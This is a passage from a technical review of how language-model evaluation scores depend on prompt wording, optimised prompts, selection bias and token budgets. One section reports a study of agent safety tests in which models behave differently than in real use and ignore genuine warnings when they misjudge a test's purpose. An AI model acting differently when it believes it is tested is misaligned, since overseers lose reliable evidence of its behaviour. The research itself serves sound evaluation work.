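Part of the apparent sensitivity comes from how answers are marked. A program that accepts only "(B)" will mark "The answer is B" wrong, so a prompt that encourages the second form lowers the score without making the model less accurate. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models, including members of the GPT and Gemini families, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. When another language model judged the answers, scores varied much less between templates than under rigid answer matching or scoring by the probabilities of the options, and the ranking of the models was more stable. Sclar and colleagues used the probabilities for their main results and found even larger spreads when they required an exact match. Their figures probably overstate how much format affects a model's ability to answer correctly, but they are a fair warning to anyone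 who still uses either scoring method.

High scores also leave less room for variation. If a change of wording multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.65, a model that scored 50% would score 62%, but a model that scored 96% would reach only 97.5%. A small spread on an old benchmark may just mean that the questions have become too easy for the model.

On harder questions, a small average effect can hide large effects on individual questions. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), from the Wharton School, found that politeness improved a model's performance on some questions and reduced it on others, with no way to predict which. Restricting the form of the answer also sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

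Later reports in the Wharton series used difficult multiple-choice questions to test other popular prompting advice. Offering the model a tip or threatening it generally made no significant difference to the overall score. Telling it to act as an expert gave no consistent benefit, though telling it to act as a small child often lowered its accuracy. Asking it to think step by step had been one of the most effective additions to a prompt in 2022. In these tests, it produced modest average gains in non-reasoning models but little or no gain in reasoning models, which already write out their working before they answer.

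Meincke and colleagues also showed that the result depends heavily on what counts as a pass. Suppose a model answers three questions correctly on 95%, 80% and 55% of attempts. Its average accuracy is 77%. It passes all three questions if it must be right on more than half of its attempts, one if it must be right on 90%, and probably none if it must be right on all of a hundred attempts. Two evaluators with identical data can therefore disagree about whether a new wording helped.

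A more elaborate prompt can start to lower scores as models improve. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) tested three OpenAI models on the GSM8K word problems with three prompts. One contained only the question, and another also asked for step-by-step reasoning. The third, called Sculpting, told the model to act as a "pure mathematical reasoning engine", show its arithmetic and use no outside common sense.

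| Model | Problems | Question only | Step by step | Sculpting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 100 | 86% | 91% | 93% |
| gpt-4o | 100 | 88% | 93% | 97% |
| gpt-5 | 1,317 | – | 96.36% | 94.00% |

In one problem, Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of attendees don't show up. She has invited 16 people and each bag costs $2, so the expected answer is 16 × 0.75 × $2 = $24. With the step-by-step prompt, gpt-4o allowed for the absent guests twice and answered $18. With Sculpting, it took the wording literally and got $24. Khan argues that Sculpting's ban on common sense protected gpt-4o from mistakes like this but made gpt-5 read problems too literally.

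The reversal is less secure than it looks in the table. Sculpting's lead on gpt-4o came from four problems, and if the two prompts were equally good, all four would favour the same prompt one time in eight. Its loss on gpt-5 is about 31 problems, too many to plausibly be an accident of which problems were in the test. However, Khan ran each combination only once. It is also uncertain which model produced the gpt-5 result, because Khan gives the model's identifier as gpt-5-preview-2024-10-01, a date ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5. Sculpting also restricts how the model may reason, so the two prompts differ in more than format.

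Harmless rewording seems to affect overall scores less than it used to, at least on short questions with one clear answer, when the marking method recognises a correct answer in any form. It still changes whether models answer some individual questions correctly. Instructions that restrict a model's reasoning or the form of its answer can still affect scores, and an instruction that helped last year's model may hurt this year's. These studies provide little evidence about long tasks in which a model acts as an agent, where misreading one instruction early on can affect everything that follows.

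### Reporting a distribution

One prompt's score is a single draw from a range of possible scores, so a better report describes the range. Suppose an evaluator runs ten equivalent prompts and gets scores of 52, 58, 60, 61, 62, 63, 64, 65, 66 and 69%. The mean is 62% and the spread is 17 points. Dropping the worst prompt would raise the mean by only about one point but cut the spread to 11. The spread depends only on the highest and lowest scores and tends to grow as the evaluator tries more prompts, so a report that gives the spread should also give the number of prompts. Quantiles are more stable. In this example, the median is 62.5%, and eight of the ten scores lie between 58% and 66%.

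The standard deviation across these prompts is 4.7 points. A score from one prompt picked at random would typically miss the mean by about that much, however many test questions were added. Averaging over ten prompts cuts this error to 4.7/√10, or about 1.5 points. When money is short, an evaluator may learn more by dividing the questions among several prompts than by running them all with one. Santana Junior and colleagues divided their test items equally among phrasings. This averages out the effect of wording, but about 39 items per phrasing is too few to measure that effect reliably.

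Mizrahi and colleagues recommend using a model's average score over many prompts to judge its robustness, and each model's score on its best prompt to choose a model for a product. A low quantile of the scores across prompts is useful to a company whose customers will write their own prompts. A random sample of paraphrases gives only a weak estimate of the maximum score over all prompts, so it is a poor guide to what a determined user could achieve.

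*Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces PromptEval, a method for estimating the whole distribution of scores across prompts with fewer runs. It starts from a grid with one row for each of I prompts and one column for each of J questions. The entry Yᵢⱼ is 1 if the model answers question j correctly under prompt i, and 0 otherwise. The true score of prompt i is the average of its row, but filling in the whole grid would take I × J runs.

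1. The evaluator runs a small sample of the pairs, chosen so that every prompt and every question appears about equally often.
2. A statistical model estimates how good each prompt is (θᵢ) and how hard each question is (βⱼ), on the assumption that the chance of a correct answer is σ(θᵢ − βⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). It can also use features of the prompts, such as their separators or a numerical summary of their meaning, so that results for one prompt inform the estimates for similar ones.
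3. The estimated score of each prompt combines the real results with predictions for the pairs that the evaluator didn't run:

   Ŝᵢ = (1/J) × [sum of observed Yᵢⱼ + sum of σ(θ̂ᵢ − β̂ⱼ) over the unobserved questions]

4. Sorting the I estimated scores gives the estimated distribution, from which the evaluator can read the mean, the median or any other quantile.

The second step corrects for some prompts happening to get easier questions than others. Suppose an easy question has β = −1 and a hard one has β = 1. Prompt P has θ = 1 but was tested only on the hard question, where it has a σ(0) = 50% chance of success. Prompt Q has θ = 0 and was tested only on the easy question, where it has a σ(1) = 73% chance. Raw averages would tend to favour Q. After estimating the two questions' difficulty from the other prompts, the model predicts an average across both questions of (88 + 50)/2 = 69% for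 P and (73 + 27)/2 = 50% for Q.

On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, PromptEval accurately estimated the quantiles of scores across 100 prompt templates, using only as many evaluations as it takes to run two templates in full.

The method's simple formula assumes that a better prompt is better on every question, which the Wharton results on politeness contradict. The resulting errors may largely cancel in an average over thousands of questions, but they make predictions for individual questions unreliable. The estimated distribution also describes only the prompts in the grid, and a hundred paraphrases of one instruction may resemble each other much more than prompts written by a hundred real users do.

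### Telling a model what the test is for

A sentence about the purpose of a test can have a much larger effect than a change of format, as OpenAI found in a study of agent safety. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) examined long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and must decide how to respond. All six models they examined had lower success rates in these tests than in similar situations in real use.

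Telling the models that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Naming the test's correct objective substantially raised their success rate, and naming a wrong one substantially lowered it. SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*, a commentary on the study, gives figures for GPT-6.1 Sol. The model succeeded 92% of the time when told that the test was checking whether it respected warnings, but 18% of the time when told that the same test was checking its resistance to prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads). This is probably because a model looking for planted instructions treats a genuine warning as one of them and ignores it.

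The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective in their reasoning. This fits the idea that models do badly when they misjudge what a test is about, although this part of the evidence is only a correlation.

The study measured safety behaviour, which is what a model chooses to do, so its 74-point swing doesn't show that a capability score would move as far. A model that can't find a flaw in a program won't gain the ability by learning that the test is about finding flaws. But a skilled model can still fail an open-ended task by pursuing the wrong goal, so an evaluator measuring capability should normally state the objective plainly. Stating the objective of a safety test may spoil the result, because agents in ordinary use aren't told that a warning is there to see whether they will obey it.

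## How can the best score reachable by prompting be estimated?

Ordinary paraphrases are a poor guide to the best score reachable by prompting, so estimating it requires a search for better prompts. The estimate will be too low if the search misses the best prompts, but taking the top score from many noisy results also inflates it, because that score is partly due to luck.

### Searching for prompts automatically

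An automatic prompt optimiser starts from a seed prompt, generates variants, scores them on tasks with known answers and keeps the best. MIPROv2, a common choice, has a language model write candidate instructions and collects worked examples from the tested model's successful runs. It then tries combinations of instructions and examples, using a statistical model of earlier results to choose each new one.

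Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced an optimiser that also learns from the text a model produces while it works. Its budget is a number of rollouts, where a rollout is one run of the system on one task, including the scoring. GEPA divides the available tasks into a feedback set and a validation set, then repeats these steps until the budget runs out:

1. Choose a parent from the pool of candidate prompts, which at first holds only the seed.
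2. Run the parent on a few feedback tasks and record the trajectories, including the model's reasoning, its tool calls and any error messages from the marking software.
3. Give the prompt, trajectories and scores to a language model, which reflects in words on why attempts failed and writes a revised prompt.
4. Run the revised prompt on the same few tasks, and discard it unless its average score beats the parent's.
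5. Score a surviving prompt on the whole validation set and add it to the pool.

At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score.

Step 1 chooses from a Pareto set of prompts. Each prompt in the set does best on at least one validation task, and no other prompt matches or beats it on every task. Suppose prompt A solves tasks 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves 1 and 2, and prompt C solves only task 4. GEPA drops B, because A does at least as well on every task and better on one. It keeps C, because no other prompt solves task 4. A leads on three tasks and C on one, so GEPA picks A as the parent with probability 3/4 and C with probability 1/4. A search that always revised the prompt with the best average would never build on C. In tests on four tasks with the open model Qwen3 8B, that rule gained 6.0 points over the seed prompts, and the Pareto rule gained 12.4.

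One of the test systems answers questions that need two documents, and its second step writes a new search query. The seed prompt for this step only named the input and output fields. GEPA's final prompt included an instruction to search for whatever was missing from the first document. For example, if that document gave the population of a small parish and the question was about the wider region, the query should name the region.

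Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with MIPROv2 and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights. These are the average scores over six benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Seed prompt | 45.2 | 53.0 |
| MIPROv2 | 47.8 | 58.7 |
| GRPO (24,000 rollouts per benchmark) | 48.9 | – |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 65.2 |

GEPA used between about 1,800 and 7,100 rollouts per benchmark, most of them to score candidates on the validation set. It beat GRPO on five of the six benchmarks and lost by 32 to 38 on AIME-2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model's score after some reinforcement learning is an upper bound on what prompting could achieve.

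### Successors and failed gains

GEPA could have scored higher within its budgets. It picks the feedback tasks in step 2 without considering the parent's weaknesses. *AdaGEPA* (Chen, Wang and Chen, 2026) replaced at most one of those tasks with one that targeted a known weakness, and got higher mean validation scores on six benchmarks with the same number of rollouts.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) made larger changes in *ESPO*. They argue that GEPA works from only a few errors at a time and tends to respond by adding more rules to the prompt. Their optimiser sorts all the training errors into a few patterns, then writes candidate prompts in four ways, one of which removes rules that do harm. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it averaged 74.7% over seven benchmarks against GEPA's 70.9%, with prompts about half as long. However, every search started from a deliberately bad prompt, such as "Refuse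 to answer" for one benchmark, so the comparison measures how well an optimiser recovers from a bad start. An evaluator who starts from a sensible prompt may see much smaller differences. In *PrefPO* (2026), three optimisers nearly tied over nine tasks, with averages of 0.875 for the paper's own method, 0.873 for MIPROv2 and 0.870 for GEPA.

Searching for a better prompt sometimes doesn't improve the score. In *MAGE* (2026), a fixed prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning scored 70.0% on a mathematics test, higher than any of the reflective optimisers. A MIPROv2 program that already included such reasoning fell from 71.1% to 68.9% after optimisation, a drop well within the reported error.

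Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) tried GEPA on two reasoning models in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, starting from one-line instructions. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, GEPA raised DeepSeek V4 Flash from 85.2% to 90.8% and Qwen3.8-27B from 82.8% to 90.4%. On HotpotQA, which asks questions that need several documents, it improved neither model, and for Qwen it returned the seed prompt. In a pilot that started from a carefully written prompt, neither GEPA nor the other optimiser in the study found a better one. DeepSeek's gain on MATH-500 came mainly from giving complete answers in a form the marking program could read, so it is weak evidence of better mathematics.

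### Optimised prompts on HELM

HELM is a public suite of benchmarks, and its leaderboards typically give every model the same fixed prompt. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) tested how much that choice matters for six models from 2024 and 2025, on seven benchmarks in mathematics, science and medicine. They compared HELM's prompt with four alternatives: the same instruction in a new layout, the new layout with a request for step-by-step reasoning, and prompts from two optimisers, MIPROv2 and one other, that also search for worked examples.

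Using the best method for each model raised the average score by about 6 points. The gain was 2.3 points for o3 Mini, a reasoning model, and 12.6 for Qwen3 4B, the smallest model. Rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks. On GSM8K's school word problems, GPT-4o originally trailed Gemini 2.0 Flash (81.1% against 84.0%) but led when each model used its best method (90.7% against 84.2%). Other reversals are less certain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet overtook o3 Mini on a test of medical calculations by 35.3% to 34.7%, but each score had a margin of error of about 3 points. The more reliable finding is that Claude drew level after starting 13 points behind.

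Almost all of the improvement came from asking for reasoning. The average score was 60.5% with HELM's prompt, 61.4% with the new layout, 66.2% with step-by-step reasoning and 66.3% with the optimisers. Aali and colleagues picked each model's best method by its test score, which favours lucky results. This can't have added much to the average gain, since step-by-step reasoning alone accounts for 5.7 of the 6 points.

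An optimiser can also lower a model's score. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, Llama 3.3 70B scored 68.5% with step-by-step reasoning and 56.5% with MIPROv2's prompt. MIPROv2 had only 35 validation questions for this test, which may be why its prompt did so poorly. GEPA gave GPT-4o its best MMLU-Pro score of any method, 73.2%, but Llama scored slightly lower with GEPA than with HELM's original prompt. An evaluator with the budget should therefore run more than one optimiser and include plain step-by-step reasoning among the candidates.

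Better prompts don't always change which model does better. In *HALLMARK* (2026), the prompt optimizer GEPA made Claude Haiku 4.5 better at detecting bad citations, but it still did worse than frontier models using the default prompt.

A score from an optimised prompt can be interpreted only if the search that produced the prompt is also reported. *DSPy* (2023), which introduced the framework that includes MIPROv2, proposed comparing models on a benchmark "with program P when compiled with strategy S".

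### The expected best of k prompts

An evaluator who tries fifty prompts on a model will probably report a higher score than one who tries five on an equally good model. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, described the same problem in the tuning of training settings. In one of their text classification experiments, logistic regression had a higher expected score than a neural network when researchers tried fewer than ten settings, but the neural network was ahead when they tried more. They proposed reporting the expected best score as a function of the number of trials, which takes no extra runs because it reuses the scores already collected.

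The same method works for prompts. Suppose an evaluator has drawn n prompts independently from some source, such as a language model asked repeatedly for new instructions, and has sorted their scores from lowest, x₁, to highest, xₙ. The expected best of k prompts is estimated by:

M(k) = Σ xᵢ · C(i−1, k−1) / C(n, k), summed over i from 1 to n

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts from n. The score xᵢ is the best in a group of k exactly when the other k − 1 members come from the i − 1 prompts ranked below it, and there are C(i−1, k−1) such groups. The weight on xᵢ is therefore the share of all groups of k in which it is the best score.

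Take the scores 52, 55, 58, 61 and 70:

| Prompts tried (k) | Weights, from lowest to highest score | Expected best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 59.2 |
| 2 | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 63.4 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 66.1 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.8 | 68.2 |
| 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 70.0 |

The 2019 version used different weights, (i/n)ᵏ − ((i−1)/n)ᵏ, which correspond to drawing prompts with replacement. The same prompt can appear twice in a group, so the estimates are too low on average. In this example, they are 62.6 for the best of two and 64.5 for the best of three. Tang, Lee and colleagues proved that these estimates are biased and derived the corrected weights in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020).

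Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) found in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* that removing the bias makes the estimator vary more from sample to sample. In their simulations, the original estimator had a smaller average squared error and less often led to choosing the wrong one of two models, so they still recommend it. The corrected estimates depend heavily on the top score when k is close to n. If the best prompt above had scored 64 instead of 70, the estimate for the best of three would fall from 66.1 to 62.5. It seems best to use either version mainly for values of k well below n, where the two also nearly agree.

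Confidence intervals are harder to get. A common method, the bootstrap, resamples the observed scores many times and recalculates the estimate each time. Tang and colleagues simulated searches with 50 trials and found that 95% bootstrap intervals for the best score in 20 trials contained the true value only about 70% of the time. Resampling can never produce a score higher than the best one observed, so it misses much of the uncertainty about the top of the range.

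The formula also assumes independent draws, but GEPA's candidates aren't independent because each one descends from earlier ones. An evaluator could instead run the whole search several times and treat each run's final prompt as one draw. M(k) describes a single prompt used for every task, whereas pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds.

### Why the winning score is too high

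The calculation above treats each score as exact. Real scores come from a limited number of questions, so the top prompt's score is likely to be inflated by chance.

Suppose twenty prompts all have a true accuracy of 60%, and the evaluator tests each on its own random set of 100 questions.

1. The standard error of each score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 points.
2. The highest of twenty independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean.
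3. The expected top score is therefore about 60 + 1.87 × 4.9 = 69%.

The winning prompt appears to be 9 points better than the average prompt when it is actually no better. This effect is called the winner's curse or the optimiser's curse.

If some prompts really are better, part of the winner's lead is genuine. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the rest, which for prompts tested on separate questions comes to:

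overstatement = (1 − h²) · σ · κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences between prompts, and κ is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are prompts (1.87 for twenty). Suppose the prompts' true accuracies vary around 60% with a standard deviation of 3 points. With the same 4.9 points of noise, σ is about 5.7 and h² about 0.27. The top score will be near 70.7% on average, but the true accuracy of the prompt that achieves it will be near 62.9%, so most of its apparent lead over the average prompt is still due to noise.

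Using the same questions for every prompt shrinks the inflation, because an easy set of questions raises all the scores together and gives no prompt an advantage. If the errors of any two prompts have correlation ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.75, the expected top score of the twenty equal prompts is about 64.6% instead of 69%. Sharing questions improves the comparison between prompts more than the estimate of any one prompt's accuracy, because an unusually easy set can still raise every score.

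Scoring the chosen prompt on a fresh test set, kept separate from the development set, removes the inflation. In the example of equal prompts, the winner's expected score on new questions is 60%. Testing several finalists on the new questions and reporting the best score brings the inflation back. The fresh score tends to fall short of the best candidate's true accuracy, because luck on the development set may have led the evaluator to pick a slightly worse prompt. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) shows that, in general, any bias in the highest of several sample averages is upward, while any bias in the cross-validated alternative is downward. A downward bias is safer when the goal is a lower bound on the best score reachable by prompting.

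Fresh questions also guard against leaks. In GEPA, the model that revises the prompt reads the details of failed tasks, and *HALLMARK* warns that this model can write facts about the dataset into the prompt. Those facts would raise the score on the development set without improving the prompt for new tasks.

These errors are large enough to matter in practice. Giummarra and colleagues simulated how much the best candidate would appear to gain if none were truly better than the seed, and compared this with the actual results on DeepSeek V4 Flash. SkillOpt, the second optimiser in their study, edits a document of advice that the model reads before each task. Figures are in points on the score each search used or its nearest equivalent.

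| Search | Gain during selection | Median gain from luck alone | Gain on held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | +1.3 | 2.6 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | +0.8 | 5.9 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | +6.0 | 6.2 | +0.4 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | +6.0 | 1.9 | +4.4 |

Only the last gain was larger than luck would typically produce, and only that one clearly held up on the test set. SkillOpt and GEPA both gained 6.0 points during selection, but SkillOpt had checked its edits 20 times on 50 problems, while GEPA had compared three candidates on 100. Even a gain larger than luck would typically produce can still fail to hold up. On Qwen3.8-27B, SkillOpt's selection score on HotpotQA rose by 15.6 points, but its test score then fell by 3.2.

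Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, used a more careful version of this check. They resampled the test questions 4,000 times, using the same resample for every prompt to preserve the correlations between prompts. Each time, they subtracted each prompt's observed gain, to simulate no prompt beating the seed, and recorded the largest gain that remained. In a toxic comment detection test, the best of 36 prompts gained 1.9 points, less than the 2.7 that chance alone would give on average. Their score was the accuracy on whichever group of comments the model handled worst, and chance produces about three times as much gain on that measure as on accuracy over the whole test. The same check can be used on an ordinary benchmark score, where the inflation would therefore be smaller.

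Some of their gains on particular groups were statistically significant for Gemma 3 12B, the model used in the search. They tested four of these gains on two other models, but none carried over, and some became significant losses. In contrast, Agrawal and colleagues had found that prompts GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9 points. Prompts that explain a task may transfer better than prompts that correct one model's tendencies. Either way, a fair comparison between models needs a separate search for each one.

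### Extrapolating beyond the prompts tried

M(k) covers only values of k up to n, the number of prompts the evaluator ran, and Dodge and colleagues made no claims about larger k. To use the results of fifty prompts to estimate the best score from a thousand, the evaluator needs an assumption about the upper tail of the scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, describes the shapes such tails can take.

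Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, worked out one such shape for training settings such as the learning rate. Near the best settings, a smooth performance surface looks like the top of a rounded hill. If S* is the best possible score and there is no noise, the chance that a random setting scores above s is then approximately:

P(score > s) = ((S* − s) / w)^(γ/2), for s close to S*

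Here w is a scale and γ is the effective number of settings that matter. The full version adds normally distributed noise. Lourie and colleagues trained 1,024 models in each of three experiments, and the scores closely matched the theory. When they fitted the curve to only 48 trials from each experiment, its confidence bands remained informative beyond 48 trials. Bands that made no assumption about the tail became useless after 8 trials.

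The estimated ceiling, S*, depends heavily on γ. Under this formula, the gap between the typical best score and S* shrinks in proportion to k^(−2/γ). Suppose doubling the number of prompts from 10 to 20 raises the best score from 70% to 72%. If γ is 2, doubling halves the gap, so the gap at 10 prompts was 4 points and the ceiling is 74%. If γ is 10, doubling cuts the gap by only 13%, so the gap at 10 prompts was about 15 points and the ceiling is about 85%. Distinguishing the two cases requires precise scores from many prompts.

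Prompts probably don't satisfy the assumptions. Unlike a learning rate, which can change by a tiny amount, a prompt changes by whole words, and it has no obvious coordinates in which its score would vary smoothly. Small additions can also change the score drastically. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse to look for harmful prompts, and found that adding a few irrelevant facts cut GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%. With those facts added, most of the model's answers literally copied the placeholder in the formatting instructions. There may still be a smooth region near the best prompts, but nobody has shown that there is one.

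Other assumptions about the tail of the score distribution give different kinds of estimate. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) assumed that rewards follow a mixture of two normal distributions and used the Gumbel distribution to approximate the best reward among n outputs from a model. The fit was close for n of 32 or more. An evaluator can use the Gumbel distribution to predict the slightly higher maximum from a slightly larger search, but because it has no upper limit, extrapolating far enough would give accuracies above 100%.

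An evaluator can test an extrapolation by fitting it to the scores from the first 50 prompts, predicting the best score among 200, and then running the other 150. An accurate prediction would support extrapolating modestly beyond 200 prompts from the same source. It wouldn't establish the highest score prompting can reach, because many curves that agree up to 200 prompts diverge later. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), a review of such methods, calls their performance extremely difficult to evaluate in practice.

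### When the search stops improving

Every method in the previous section estimates the best score available from one source of prompts. A flat curve therefore doesn't show that the model has reached its limit, because a different source may produce a much higher score.

In the *ESPO* experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 32.6% of the GSM8K word problems with a bad seed prompt. Starting from that prompt, MIPROv2 and two other optimisers raised the score to about 37%, while GEPA raised it to 96.8%. An evaluator who had run only the first three might have concluded from their agreement that the model could barely do school mathematics. Their agreement was weak evidence because they had failed in the same way, each finishing with a prompt of only 84 characters, compared with GEPA's 660.

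A search can also plateau because good prompts are rare. Suppose one in a thousand prompts that a generator writes adds 30 points and the rest are about equally good. A hundred tries have a 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, chance of missing the rare kind, in which case their scores would give no evidence that it exists.

Nobody can measure the elicitation gap directly, but Giummarra and colleagues list signs that better prompts may add little: the baseline is already strong, carefully written prompts don't help, and gains during selection disappear on new tasks. These signs are stronger evidence when the failed methods differed greatly from each other and at least one of them had worked on similar tasks.

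### Can theory give an upper bound?

The theorems discussed earlier prove that some tasks can't be solved with any prompt, but they don't give the maximum score a particular model can reach on a particular benchmark. Two papers from 2026 seem to come closer to providing that maximum.

*ESPO* gives a lower bound on the accuracy of the prompt its search will find, relative to the best achievable accuracy. That best accuracy is an unknown in the formula, so the bound can't be used to calculate it. One term in the bound, the error from picking the wrong candidate, shrinks as the optimiser resamples its 30 validation examples more often, although resampling adds no new information about the prompts. The proof avoids this difficulty by assuming that the best candidate already wins more than half of the resamples, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge they haven't verified for each dataset. The bound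 also includes a bonus that grows without limit as the number of search strategies increases, because it models their accuracies with a normal distribution, even though real accuracies can't exceed 100%.

*LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026) proves that if two equally common situations look identical to a system but require opposite answers, no amount of further reasoning can raise its average accuracy on them above 50%. This upper limit is occasionally useful, for example when a test question leaves out a fact that the answer depends on. But most capability tests supply the necessary information, and then the theorem sets no limit.

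The same paper describes how to find an inner and an outer bound on a system's capability by testing it on many specially designed tasks, called probes. The number of probes is a serious obstacle, since the formula for a sufficient number gives more than 10²² for just ten situations with two possible actions each and a precision of 0.1. A deeper problem is that the outer bound holds only if the system's performance on every probe is within a known distance of the best it could do. An evaluator who could guarantee that would already know how to elicit the system's full capability.

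## How does the score depend on how many tokens the model may use?

Besides the prompt, the token budget also affects the score. This is the total number of tokens a model may read and write on one task. A larger budget raises the score more for some models and tasks than for others.

Agents can use millions of tokens on one task because a harness usually sends the whole history back to the model at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads 2,000 tokens at the first step and 200,000 at the hundredth. Over all 100 steps, it reads 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 10 million tokens. Researchers call the computing power spent on this work "inference compute" or "test-time compute".

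### Seven benchmarks at large budgets

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the effect of much larger token budgets. Their main experiment tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 on five benchmarks. They also reused AISI's earlier results on two cybersecurity benchmarks: a set of 71 hacking exercises, attempted by ten models, and The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, attempted by five.

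All six models in the main experiment used the same simple harness, in which the model reasons, uses a tool if the task provides any, and reads the result. When the history passed 130,000 tokens, the harness replaced the older parts of the history with a summary written by the model. This step, called context compaction, lets a run continue after its full history is too long for the model's input. The model could submit up to 999 answers per task, but a second model ended the run if three or more answers in a row meant the same thing.

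Each model had five attempts at every task under each of two conditions. With oracle feedback, the harness reported whether each answer was correct, and the run stopped at the first correct one. On HealthBench, which gives partial credit, the harness reported how many points the answer had scored. Without feedback, it reported only that the answer had been saved. In both conditions, the harness then prompted the model to refine its answer or try a substantially different approach.

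Oracle feedback can let a model raise its score by guessing. A model with no idea of the answer to a four-option question would get it right within four tries, so McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions.

### Drawing a capability curve

A capability curve plots the score against the token budget. Let sᵢ be the best score that trajectory i reaches, which for most of these benchmarks is 1 if any submitted answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Let κᵢ be the number of tokens the model has used when it first reaches that score. With N trajectories, the curve is:

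S(t) = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ t), summed over i

Here 1(κᵢ ≤ t) equals 1 if trajectory i reached its best score within t tokens, and 0 otherwise. Suppose three of five trajectories find a correct answer, after 0.4, 2 and 9 million tokens, and the other two never do. The score is 20% at a budget of 1 million tokens, 40% at 5 million and 60% at 10 million.

One set of long runs can produce the whole curve, but the scores it gives for small token budgets may be misleading. METR (2026), in a review of capability metrics, points out that cutting off a long run is equivalent to running a separate short test only if the model's behaviour doesn't depend on what it expects to happen later. A model that knew it had only a million tokens might skip some checks and submit an answer sooner.

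The curve also can't fall, because a trajectory keeps its credit even if the model later replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. In a footnote, McFadyen and colleagues report that solve rates in the condition without feedback fell on most benchmarks when they scored only the first or last answer, which is closer to what a user would receive. They fell most on HealthBench, where models found a good answer and then made it worse, and not at all on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repairs. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submitted answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

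To judge whether a curve was still rising at the largest budget they tested (the cap), McFadyen and colleagues used its growth over the last doubling:

g = [S(cap) − S(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

The growth rate g is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model scores 60% at 5 million tokens and 63% at a cap of 10 million, g is 3/log₁₀(2), or about 10 points. A curve counted as having levelled off if g was below 1 point. On a small benchmark, a single success can decide whether a curve meets that threshold. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had only 12 tasks in this study, so each model had 60 trajectories per feedback condition. One success in the second half of the budget adds 1.7 points to the score, which makes g about 5.5.

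### Gains beyond the usual budget

The study compared each model's score at the cap with its score at the budget other evaluators typically allow. Where typical budgets covered a range, it measured the gain from the top of the range. The last column of the table shows each average gain divided by log₁₀(cap ÷ typical budget), because some budgets grew much more than others.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
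|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, with reported margins of ±10.4 points on Humanity's Last Exam and ±11.0 on FrontierMath. Scores on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, rose only a little, but its token budget also grew by only a third. Its gain per tenfold increase in tokens was close to FrontierMath's, and all six models were still improving at the cap.

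AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a blog post on the same research, reports a much larger gain for coding. Performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro improved by about 25% when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The two accounts are compatible because the study's small gains start from higher budgets, 7.3 and 16 million tokens, by which point the models had already made most of the improvement the post describes. AISI doesn't specify whether 25% means percentage points or a relative increase. The models averaged about 66% on these benchmarks at the caps, so they would have scored roughly 41% at 1 million tokens if the gain is in percentage points, or 53% if it is relative.

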